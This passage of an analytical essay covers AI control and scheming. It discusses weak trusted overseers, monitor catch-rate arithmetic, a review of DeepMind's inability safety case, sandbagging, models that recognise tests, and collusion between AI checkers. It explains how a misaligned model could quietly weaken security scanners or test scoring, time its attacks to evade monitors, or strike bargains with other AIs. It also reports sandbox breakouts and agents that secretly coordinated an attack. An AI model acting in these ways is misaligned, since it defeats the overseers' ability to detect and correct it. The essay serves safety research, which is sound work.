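Being wrong about the cautious assumptions only wastes effort, but developers need evidence for the hopeful ones.

The argument that the AI is safe does not depend on its work being useful, since restrictions could contain the AI just as well if it produced only nonsense. But useful work is the reason for running the AI, and assuming that the AI is hostile makes its work harder to rely on, since a hostile AI might sabotage its research.

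In this argument, the untrusted AI has the same level of ability as an attacker and as a worker. The large difference in ability is between that AI and its overseer.

### Why the overseer is weaker

Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* counts people and very weak AIs such as GPT-4 as trusted overseers, but not a second copy of the AI being monitored, because it might collude with the first. A company can therefore safely use only as much AI ability for defence as its best trusted model has, and that model may be much less capable than the best one it owns.

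The two differ partly because a common reason for trusting a model is that it is too weak to scheme. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* discusses tests of whether a model could plausibly be scheming, based on properties such as how much hidden reasoning it can do. A model that is good at hidden reasoning would fail such a test even if it had never misbehaved. Redwood Research expects models to start failing well before they pose most of the danger, though this is less likely if their reasoning stays readable. Developers would then no longer be able to use a model as a trusted overseer, even though it was still too weak to be a serious threat.

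On the 0-to-100 scale used earlier, suppose the newest model is at 75 and the strongest trusted one is at 60. The threat half of the argument must assume an AI at 75, while the defence half can rely on a trusted model at 60 plus whatever people add. If the newest model gains 2 points a month and the trusted one gains 1, the gap grows from 15 points to 27 in a year. If models can be trusted only because they are weak, the trusted model stays at 60 and the gap reaches 39. Better checks of models' motives would narrow the gap without making any model more able.

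In a statement quoted in the comments on John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Redwood Research accepts that control needs this gap to be small. It expects that control alone won't be able to ensure safety with wildly superintelligent AI.

As long as the gap in ability is small, a weaker overseer has some advantages. It only has to recognise an attack in progress, which Carlsmith considers much easier than finding and blocking every possible attack in advance. The red team that tests the safeguards also has advantages that the AI lacks. Clymer and colleagues point out that the team has private knowledge of the countermeasures, can try one attack after another, and can use other AIs.

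However, equal ability would not guarantee a successful defence. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one hired to guard a museum painting and the other to steal it. The guard may realise that the thief has countless ways to take the painting, most of which look innocent until it is too late. Carlsmith thinks restrictions are most promising for early AIs. He thinks developers should rely on them only temporarily, while using those AIs' work to learn how to give later AIs safe motives.

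### Bounds and forecasts

A control argument is meant to set a bound by showing that the safeguards will hold even if the AI is hostile and attacks as well as it can. That pessimistic assumption can be right for this purpose but badly wrong when used to forecast how likely a disaster is.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) compares this kind of caution to cryptography. A cryptographer designs a code on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message, without believing that this usually happens. The resulting code works whether or not anyone is listening, while one that assumes privacy may fail once someone listens. But the assumption would be a poor guide for estimating how many of a company's messages outsiders read last year. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing when to believe that things will go badly from when to work on the cases where they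 do.

Shlegeris also warns against treating bad luck as an opponent. A hostile AI looks for gaps in its restrictions, so closing most of them achieves little if it can find the rest. Training involves no such search for hostile AIs, so if half the AIs that training might produce were harmless, developers would have an even chance of getting a harmless one. Developers can therefore reasonably predict that a hostile and able AI will find the weakest safeguard, but they need to estimate the chance of hostility separately, because taking it for granted means assuming much of the forecast's conclusion.

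A bound on risk is stronger when both the threat and defence halves of the argument are pessimistic. A developer may assume that the AI is better at attacking than its tests suggest and that the overseer is less skilled than it has shown. If the safeguards still hold under these assumptions, they should also hold in milder conditions. If they do not, the developer has failed to prove that the AI is safe, but this does not show that disaster is likely.

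The effect of stacking cautious assumptions depends on whether they tend to be true together. Suppose a developer makes five:

- The AI is hostile.
- It is much better at attack than its tests suggest.
- The trusted model misses most warning signs.
- Human reviewers add nothing.
- The company reacts too late to any warning.

Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of being as bad as assumed. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If a single cause makes them all true or all false, the chance is one in ten. If they are partly linked, so that the first has a 10% chance and each of the others has a 50% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance is one in 160.

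Some correlation is likely. A hostile AI has a reason to hide its ability in tests, and a company in a hurry may both neglect its reviews and ignore warnings. Milder combinations might also be enough for a disaster. If any three of the five were enough, the chance would be about 0.9% even if they were independent, more than 800 times the chance of all five. A forecaster can therefore go wrong by treating the worst case as the expected one, or by multiplying small probabilities and dismissing the danger.

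A bound can also fail if one of its supposedly cautious assumptions is not cautious enough. Leike's main doubt about control is whether developers can estimate the AI's ability reliably. The red team only has to estimate how well the AI could attack, not get it to attack that well, and success at breaking out of a test is fairly easy to score. But he sees no good way of knowing when the red team has tested enough, and if it has underestimated the AI, the restrictions may have added very little safety. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A reader of Leike's post suggested giving the AI advantages in testing that it would not have in use. This would add a safety margin, but developers would still have to judge how large it should be.

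### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who needs only one success can have a large advantage, even against a monitor that seems excellent. Suppose an AI makes 100 harmful attempts and the monitor has a 99% chance of catching each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it catches them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through.

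*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) argues the other side for computer break-ins. An intruder has to avoid leaving any sign that a defender might notice, and the more systems an incident spreads to, the more likely someone is to discover it. Suppose a monitor catches only 10% of harmful acts and an AI's plan requires 20 of them. The chance that all 20 go unnoticed is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the monitor catches at least one in about 88% of cases.

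Both calculations are correct, and they differ in how many undetected acts the AI needs and in how people respond to a detection.

| Monitor's catch rate | What the AI needs | Response to a detection | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | One undetected act in 100 attempts | The company carries on | 63% |
| 99% | One undetected act | The company shuts the AI down | 1% |
| 10% | One undetected act | The company shuts the AI down | 90% |
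| 10% | 20 undetected acts | The company shuts the AI down | 12% |

With the better monitor, shutting the AI down after the first detection cuts its chance of success from 63% to 1%, because it then succeeds only if its first attempt goes unnoticed. A company that explains away each incident and keeps the AI running loses most of the protection its monitor could give. The reasoning in Anthropic's risk report that catching one of many attempts would probably be enough therefore holds for harms that take many steps, and only if the company acts on what it catches.

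These results also depend on whether the monitor catches or misses each attempt independently. If the attempts are so alike that it catches either all of them or none, a monitor with a 99% catch rate stops all 100 attempts 99% of the time, compared with 37% if they are independent. A monitor with a 10% catch rate misses all 20 acts 90% of the time, compared with 12%. Similarity between attempts therefore helps a defender who has to catch every attempt, but hurts a defender who has to catch only one.

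A capable schemer would choose carefully when to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues describe AIs that misbehave only when they see a plausible chance of success, and warn that many such AIs might act at once after a long period without incident. A catch rate measured on clumsy misconduct could therefore greatly overestimate how often overseers would catch well-timed attempts. But timing an attempt well requires the AI to judge correctly when its overseers are likely to miss something, which is a demanding assumption about its capability.

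Overseers may also lack the resources to check everything. In an example from Carlsmith, they check one action in a thousand, and an escape takes five actions. The chance that all five go unchecked is 99.5%. If the escape took a thousand actions, that chance would fall to about 37%. Spot checks are therefore useful against long plans but give almost no protection against short ones. Carlsmith expects cheap, fast AI overseers to ease the shortage of oversight, provided companies devote enough computing power to them.

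### Why risk rises with ability

Redwood Research gives three reasons why more capable AIs pose more risk from misalignment. They are more likely to be scheming without anyone noticing, because they can do more reasoning that people cannot see. Companies use them more and give them more freedom, because supervision slows down an AI that could work alone. And they are better at causing harm if they try, for example by quietly sabotaging research during their assigned work, escaping the company's control, or taking power after an escape. Taking power is hard even then, since the AI would have to outcompete people.

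The risk is the chance that an AI is scheming, multiplied by the chance that it gets an opportunity and the chance that it succeeds. If all three double, the risk becomes eight times as large.

Redwood Research also estimates the risk at companies that make no special effort against hidden misalignment, though it calls its figures very uncertain. It judges AIs that make AI research three times as fast to be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure is about 5% for AIs that make it ten times as fast, and 25% for AIs just able to automate it fully. These figures can be modest even though Redwood Research treats the AI as hostile when designing safeguards, because they are forecasts that allow for the AI being harmless.

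Between the first two levels, the research speed-up roughly triples while the estimated risk grows twentyfold. Safeguards that were adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next, so a developer has to test the bound again for each new model.

### Whether early schemers are the main danger

Wentworth argues that control research guards against a small part of the risk. He simplifies the future into two stages: an early AI of about human level that transforms research, then superintelligence. Control research tries to stop the early AI from scheming successfully. Wentworth finds it sensible to estimate a 2% to 20% chance that this AI would succeed, but thinks most of the danger comes from the superintelligence.

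In the story he considers most typical, a company asks the early AI how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the answer without building the superintelligence, so the company trusts the answer, builds it and loses control. The early AI never schemes, though it may flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for their favourite ideas. Even a reliable test for scheming would therefore not catch the error.

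In Wentworth's argument, the early AI may be mediocre at both deception and research, and a later system has the dangerous ability. His pessimism is consistent because it does not require an AI that is brilliant at deception and useless at research. It also fits the concern of Bowkis and colleagues that honest AIs could produce a mistaken safety assessment. But the argument still relies on people failing to recognise bad research and on companies going ahead without good evidence.

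Shlegeris replied that these were fair limits of control, but they did not persuade him that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thinks stopping early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale is clearly valuable. He also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, though he says the field has mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that is technically simpler. Even complete success at getting useful research from schemers would not prevent honest slop, which is poor work from AIs that are not scheming. Shlegeris treats getting good research from those AIs as a separate problem.

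Another reader put numbers on Wentworth's two stages, assuming a 10% risk of disaster in the early stage and 99% in the later one. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Halving the early risk through control raises it to 0.95%, while cutting the later risk from 99% to 98% through alignment research raises it to 1.8%. The reader concluded that both were worth billions of dollars, but on these figures alignment research adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival. This advantage depends on how high the later risk is. If the later risk were 50% and similar alignment research cut it to one in three, the chance of survival would start at 45%. Control would raise it to 47.5% and alignment research to 60%, so alignment research would add only six times as much.

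Both versions of the calculation assume that a billion dollars buys the same improvement in the odds at either stage, which nobody has shown. They also treat the stages as separate. If a scheming early AI would sabotage the research meant to make the superintelligence safe, control also lowers the later risk, and the calculation undervalues control. Eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their real disagreement but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early AIs to be unlikely or relatively easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

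One commenter worried that control might prevent the small disasters that would alarm people in time. Shlegeris answered that the same objection applies to alignment research, and that control might catch an AI in the act. A caught attempt could alarm people without a disaster, if the company made it public and other developers believed it.

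## Safety cases that rest on a model being unable to scheme

Control is burdensome because developers have to restrict and watch an AI as if it were hostile. They could relax many of the restrictions if they could show that the AI was unable to scheme successfully. Such an inability argument reverses the pessimist's asymmetry. In the threat half, developers assume the AI is too weak to deceive its overseers, while they rely on the same AI to write software and help with research.

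In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a detailed argument of this kind about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time. Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

### The argument, claim by claim

DeepMind concluded that the model could not cause severe harm when used inside the company, even if it was misaligned. The harms it had in mind were sabotage of code, of research and of people's decisions. In outline, the argument has five steps:

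1. Ordinary oversight stops people inside a company from causing severe harm, unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do.
2. Companies will oversee AIs at least as well as they oversee employees, and AIs resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.
3. A misaligned AI would therefore need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm.
4. It would also need at least basic situational awareness.
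5. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both abilities, because it did worse than people on tests of stealth and failed tests of situational awareness.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness as the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting the model runs in.

If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. DeepMind's conclusion would then hold even if it had misjudged one of these abilities, but DeepMind could still be wrong that harm requires both. If a model could do severe harm without stealth, the conclusion would depend entirely on the tests of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing that the model lacks both abilities, so that the conclusion holds even if one turns out to be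 unnecessary for severe harm.

They also point out that developers are working to build the abilities that the model must lack for the safety case to hold. An agent is more useful if it knows which files it can reach and who will read its work. Stealth draws on planning and on understanding what people think, which are also useful. Models will probably gain situational awareness first, because ordinary office work requires it, and the safety case would then rest only on their inability to act stealthily. DeepMind expected its argument to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but did not specify a measurable sign that the argument no longer held.

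### The scores, and where newer models stand

DeepMind built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In Strategic Rule Breaking, a stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests if it breaks the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model has to work out when it can break the rules without being caught. In Max Tokens, a test of situational awareness, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time. The model can finish its task only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

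The comparison between the model and people was less clear than the argument needed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reports that the model did better than people on two of the five stealth tests, and that the human scores came from few people and varied a lot. In the decision sabotage test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. Barrett and colleagues think this test measures persuasion more than stealth, and they give more weight to the model's poor results at covering its tracks and at getting forbidden content past an automated monitor.

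In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, results broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models. Outside evaluators found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google still judged that this propensity was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

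Those scores are now a year old. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets a formal threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically assesses the model's risks, and may consider its inclinations and the defences around it as well as its ability. Google therefore has a procedure for models too capable for an inability argument, but the framework does not list which models have reached the threshold.

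*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that newer Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a more adversarial tester. Gemini 3 models also showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. These results do not measure how well a model could hide misconduct if it tried. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a reason to think that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable models.

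### The outside review

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on DeepMind's case for three months. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, and looked for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a claim. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the tendency of people who write a safety case to believe it. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

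The reviewers judged the case by the standard of a real deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. They praised its clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. But they concluded that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in real use.

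In one of their three counter-cases, Barrett and colleagues dispute DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had listed "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, but they found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. Their two main counter-examples involve faulty software. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, software installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

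Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which includes losses above $1 billion, but CrowdStrike's easily exceeds it. Both were accidents, so they are imperfect evidence about sabotage. Among the millions of changes companies make to their software, a few will do great damage by chance, while a saboteur has to know in advance which change will do it. Still, they show that a single change can get through ordinary checks and cause enormous harm within hours. Someone who made such a change on purpose could pass it off as a mistake. The two cases count heavily against the claim that severe harm always requires top-human stealth, but less against the narrower claim that a long campaign of sabotage would require it.

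AIs may also be harder to oversee than employees, partly because they produce so much work and copies of the same model share blind spots. Human reviewers get tired and tend to trust machines too readily. DeepMind had raised several of these objections itself but had not resolved them.

A second counter-case is that the tests mostly examined the model alone. In use, a model has instructions, a memory, tools and monitors around it, and the reviewers count it as one of eleven parts of the system that needs assessing. The other parts can supply some of the ability it lacks. The model may learn where it is running from its instructions and stored notes, so it has less to work out. A series of steps may get past a monitor that checks each step separately, so the model needs less skill at concealment. If the company tests a bare model and deploys one with memory and tools, the threat half of its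 argument understates the model's access.

The remaining objection is that no set of tests can justify deployment without evidence that the company behind the model controls updates, protects its tests from tampering and resists commercial pressure to reduce oversight. Aviation and nuclear regulators expect evidence about the organisation as well as the product.

### When AI helps to build its own oversight

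DeepMind's argument relies on good oversight to show that the model cannot cause severe harm. If the company lets the model help build that oversight, the argument becomes circular. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind uses Gemini models to write, review and maintain its developers' tools, including monitoring systems and the software that runs safety tests.

The reviewers describe how a misaligned model could exploit this. It might write a search pattern that makes a security scanner skip certain files, or slightly loosen the scoring of a safety test. Engineers approve the change because it is small and they have come to trust the model's work. Months later, the company uses the weakened tools to test and approve a more capable successor, which then causes harm.

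The first model would probably need situational awareness to choose its target. It would not need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, because people cannot closely review everything it writes and it never has to attempt severe harm itself. Even if it were as poor at stealth as DeepMind's tests suggest, it could still undermine the safety case for its successor.

Barrett and colleagues think deliberate sabotage of this kind has low to moderate but rising plausibility. They consider a similar failure without any bad intent highly plausible unless companies guard against it. In that case, engineers hand over more work as the model proves reliable and check less of it, until they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a fault.

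A safety case can sometimes avoid this circularity by testing a model with tools built by people and earlier models. If an earlier model was unable to scheme, the tools it built may contain mistakes but should not contain deliberate sabotage. The case for each model then depends partly on the case for the one before it. If any model in the sequence was able and willing to corrupt the tools, every later test that relies on them is suspect.

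In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett and five co-authors work out how a company might avoid the problem. Their example is RobotCorp, an imaginary robotics company that wants an agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write code for its products. RobotCorp wants the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000, and allows scheming to account for at most a quarter of that limit, or 1 in 40,000.

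RobotCorp formally restates DeepMind's argument as linked claims, assumptions and objections. The restatement shows that the argument treats oversight of AIs as equivalent to oversight of people, and AI stealth as equivalent to human stealth. RobotCorp withdraws the assumption about oversight because the assumption did not quantify how good the oversight had to be, so no measurement could count against it.

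The co-authors instead assume an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. It has read all the code, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over any number of changes. But it cannot alter the checking tools or the record that links each change to an approved purpose. RobotCorp must show that its checks would catch a stated share of this adversary's attacks. The argument began with an AI too weak to scheme, but it now allows for a very capable one and has become mainly a control argument. The co-authors suggest that DeepMind's original was arguably a control argument too, because it depended on DeepMind's oversight, which a customer who buys the model does not get.

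RobotCorp's argument works only if the agent has not shaped the tools that check its work. If the agent helped to build a tool, that tool no longer counts as an independent check. If three tools each miss 20% of attacks, an attack gets past all three 0.8% of the time when their misses are independent, but 20% of the time if the agent made them all miss the same attacks.

Nobody has tested these controls, since RobotCorp is fictional and its evidence is still "to be gathered". The rule about tools also conflicts with the plan to have AI do safety research, because monitors and tests are among the most useful things such an AI could build. Developers could still use the AI's tools if they confirmed the results with tools it had not influenced, but they would save less labour than they hoped.

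### What a failed test can mean

A model that fails a test of stealth may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. The model may also fail by chance. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts in its tests. A model with a 6% chance of succeeding on each attempt would fail all 50 about 5% of the time, and in real use it might get thousands of attempts.

The number of tests can exaggerate how much they establish. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven situational awareness tests essentially measured whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the researchers count about three distinct tests. The tests also record only what the model does, so a model that notices the setting and leaves it alone gets the same score as one that never notices.

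The model may also be sandbagging, or failing the tests on purpose, which would weaken this argument. To do this without getting caught, it must recognise the test and hide that it is holding back. That takes some of the situational awareness and stealth that the tests are meant to detect, so a model with both abilities could fake the failures of a model with neither. Faking failure is probably easier than sabotaging a company, so a model might learn to sandbag before it became dangerous. DeepMind acknowledged the possibility, but the reviewers found that DeepMind had taken no steps to rule it out.

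Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower than the older Gemini 2.5 models on one stealth test, Oversight Pattern. Sandbagging could cause a drop like this, but so could chance, a change in training or unsuitable prompts, and the score alone cannot show which did. Google does not suggest that the model was sandbagging.

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a failed test should reassure a developer. Suppose the developer starts with a 5% belief that the model is able to scheme and is hiding it, and a 95% belief that it is unable. A model that is unable always fails the tests. If the tests expose a model that is hiding its ability 80% of the time, such a model still fails 20% of the time:

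chance of hidden ability after a failure = (0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 1%

If the tests never expose a model that hides its ability to scheme, that model fails them as reliably as one that is unable to scheme. The chance that the developer's model is hiding this ability therefore stays at 5%, however many tests it fails.

With the better tests, further failures by the model would lower the 1% figure only if one test might expose an ability that the previous test missed. More capable models may also be more likely to hide an ability and harder to expose. If the starting belief that a model is hiding an ability is 20%, and the tests expose hidden abilities 40% of the time, a model that fails a test still has a 13% chance of hiding the ability.

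A developer could estimate how often its tests expose hidden abilities by training a model to conceal a known skill and measuring how often the tests reveal it. The estimate might not apply to a model that learned to hide its abilities another way.

### The risk rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic rates the risk from its models on broader grounds than inability. In June 2026, it rated the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 as "very low" in the model's system card, a report on testing that a company publishes with a model. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary, which had given the rating as "low". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties, and its summary also discussed the covert capabilities Anthropic had observed. Anthropic raised its rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1 after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it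 less certain.

In November, the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security described the tests that month in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Testers placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

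These rates mainly measure willingness, because the test weakens the sandbox and records how often the model takes the opportunity to break out. The fall from 39% is no reason to think that Mythos 5.2 is less able to break out than Mythos 5, especially as the newer model is better at finding software bugs. If the rating relies on inability at all, it probably relies on the model lacking strong covert capabilities, which Anthropic's August risk report judged earlier models unlikely to have. Mythos 5.2 could be excellent at finding bugs and still be unable to hide serious misconduct for long, but only tests of concealment could provide evidence for that.

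Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models usually behaved more safely when they recognised a test, although some misbehaved instead.

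Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 scenarios and behaves well in all 96, but misbehaves in two of the other four. Testers would record a misconduct rate of 2%, even though the model misbehaved half the time when it suspected nothing. The rate could stay near 2% in real use if the model is as suspicious there as in tests, but it could rise to nearly 50% if the model rarely suspects a test there. Frequent suspicion during tests is therefore most worrying if the model can tell tests from real work.

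Anthropic has reasonable grounds for its rating. Opus 5.5 misbehaved in the sandbox at almost the same rate, apparently while voicing suspicion less often, so suspicion alone probably does not explain the low figure. Anthropic itself disclosed the problem, and it had already raised its rating from "very low" to "low" when incidents justified the change. Its monitors also offer some protection even if the model is sometimes willing to misbehave.

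A model that could reliably recognise tests might behave well in them, underperform on measures of concealment and misbehave only when monitoring was weak. This one ability would then undermine the evidence about the model's conduct, its covert capabilities and its monitors. Anthropic could look for the ability by comparing how often the model expresses suspicion of being tested during tests and during real work, though this would miss any unexpressed suspicion.

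## Whether AIs set to check one another would collude

A developer could use other AIs to check whether an AI is hiding something. In AI control, the overseer is usually an older and weaker model, because a second copy of the newest one might collude with the first. If developers could prevent collusion, they could use their strongest AIs as overseers, which would close the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it watches.

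### Many AIs with different jobs

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of superintelligent AIs without trusting any of them. His later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), divides a large project among AIs with different jobs. Some compete to propose plans and criticise the alternatives. People choose a plan, with advice from AIs that compete to find problems in it. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, while other AIs monitor the work and report to people.

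According to Drexler, collusion gets harder when there are many AIs, when they differ in training and aims, and when they can exchange information only through a few narrow channels. It also gets harder when each AI handles a single question with no memory of earlier ones, knows little about its wider situation, and could ruin the scheme by refusing to take part. He thinks ordinary engineering favours most of these conditions anyway, since a company that wants reliable answers has good reason to use varied critics. He needs only one practical arrangement that prevents collusion to answer people who say superintelligent AIs would inevitably collude, so he does not claim that every group of AIs would be safe.

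Adding more AIs helps prevent collusion only if the conspiracy needs nearly all of them. One commenter on Drexler's argument pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can find enough allies for a coup more easily. Suppose each AI independently has a 20% chance of being willing to join a conspiracy. If the conspiracy needs every member, the chance that all are willing is about 0.03% in a group of five and practically zero in a group of 20. If it needs any three members, the chance that enough are willing is about 6% in a group of five but 79% in a group of 20.

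### A bargain that people cannot join

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that playing AIs off against one another would stop working once they were advanced enough. He imagined 20 superintelligences with different aims, plus humanity, and thought the 20 would naturally cooperate and leave humanity out.

In his example, an AI that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design. Misaligned AIs also form a coalition in the AI 2027 scenario.

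People could not join such a bargain, because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot tell which promises it would keep. Yudkowsky added that if people could tell, they would not need a group of rival AIs, because they could negotiate with a single AI or build one that they knew would cooperate.

This objection assumes that AIs will understand one another far better than people understand any of them. That is consistent, since a superintelligence might be able to analyse systems that baffle human researchers. But the same ability would make an AI an excellent informer. If it can tell that another AI will keep a secret promise, it can probably also tell when another AI is planning to deceive people. The objection therefore holds only if every AI able to expose the plan would rather join it, or if people could not use what an informer told them. The first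 condition depends on what AIs want, which high ability alone does not establish.

People might benefit from having one honest AI among several, even without knowing which one it was, if they could check its evidence. If each of ten AIs independently had a 30% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one was honest would be 97%. If all ten came from the same training and were either all honest or all dishonest, that chance would still be 30%.

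Drexler does not say that AIs lack the skill to coordinate, although his proposal seems to assume the opposite asymmetry, with AIs that are good at catching one another and bad at coordinating. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* proposes to make collusion a losing strategy, even for the most self-interested superintelligence, by restricting what each AI knows and whom it can reach. The proposal is consistent if these restrictions hinder conspirators more than they hinder critics.

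A critic needs context to recognise a deceptive plan, and the same context could help it collude by guessing what the planner wants and what it might offer. Yudkowsky worried that AIs watching one another for deception have to think about other minds and about deceiving them, and he would rather not build AIs that practise this. He thought it less dangerous, though still very dangerous, to build a single AI that thinks only about an engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to reason about minds. Other readers doubted that developers could keep AIs' knowledge separate when the strongest models learn from much of the same text, or limit their communication when many of them work on the internet.

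Drexler replied that some restrictions would work even on copies of one model. Developers could deny the copies a shared clock, for example, which would make it harder for them to time a joint action. Developers could also save an AI's state and rerun it many times with altered inputs, so that an AI planning to deceive them could not be sure which run was real.

Yudkowsky and Drexler are partly discussing different levels of ability. Yudkowsky excluded human-level intelligences from bargains that rely on verifying another mind's commitments. In his exchange with Drexler, he accepted that people might get relatively weak AIs not to cooperate with one another, but asked how such AIs could stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler thought the weaker AIs could first help people plan and build strong physical defences, and rehearse attacks on those defences. Much of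 the dispute is therefore about whether there will be a period when AIs are useful enough to help build the defences but cannot yet make bargains that people are unable to disrupt.

### What collusion requires

AIs with different aims can collude only if they have something to agree on, a way to communicate, trust that the others will keep their word, and enough to gain to justify the risk. Three kinds of safeguard affect these conditions differently.

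| What collusion needs | Varied models | Separate information | Rewards for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared aims or a bargain | Shared aims are less likely, but a bargain is still possible | Each AI knows less about what the others want | People can offer a competing bargain |
| A way to communicate | The AIs have fewer habits in common that could serve as a code | Direct channels are closed, though hidden ones may remain | An AI that receives an offer can hand it over as evidence |
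| Trust that the others will keep the deal | Each AI finds the others harder to predict | Nobody can easily check whether the others kept their word | Each AI knows that the others have a reason to defect |
| Enough gain | Little direct effect | The chance of success is harder to judge | The conspiracy has to offer more |

Copies of one model are the hardest case for these safeguards. They are likely to have the same aims, and a copy can predict what another will do by working out what it would do itself, so two copies might cooperate without communicating. This makes collusion a particular worry for debate, where the two sides are often copies.

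When AIs have different aims, whether a checker gains by colluding depends partly on how much it trusts the other AI and how likely the plan is to succeed. Suppose a checker finds a hidden plan to seize control of resources worth 100 units. The planner promises it half, and the checker would receive a reward of 10 units for reporting the plan. If the checker stays silent, the plan has a 50% chance of success, and failure is worth nothing. If the checker is sure that the planner will keep the promise, silence is worth 0.5 × 50, or 25 units, which is more than the reward. If it thinks there is only a 30% chance that the planner will keep the promise, silence is worth 7.5 units and reporting is the better choice. Reporting is also better if the plan has only a 10% chance of success, because silence is then worth 5 units even with complete trust.

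People can compete for an AI's cooperation against a conspiracy that is risky or short of trust, but not against one that is nearly certain to succeed and whose members can verify one another's promises. Yudkowsky's objection describes the second kind. Two AIs with exactly opposite aims also could not make a deal that benefited both, since any gain for one would be a loss for the other. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build such a pair with current methods, and two AIs whose aims merely differ could both prefer sharing the universe to letting people shut them down.

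Rewards for reporting bring two further problems. The AI must believe that people will deliver the reward, and an AI that wants it has a reason to invent conspiracies. People can discourage false reports only if they can tell them from true ones, so the safeguard still relies on some human ability to check evidence.

### The agents that found a way to talk

OpenAI's agents had found a way to communicate before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

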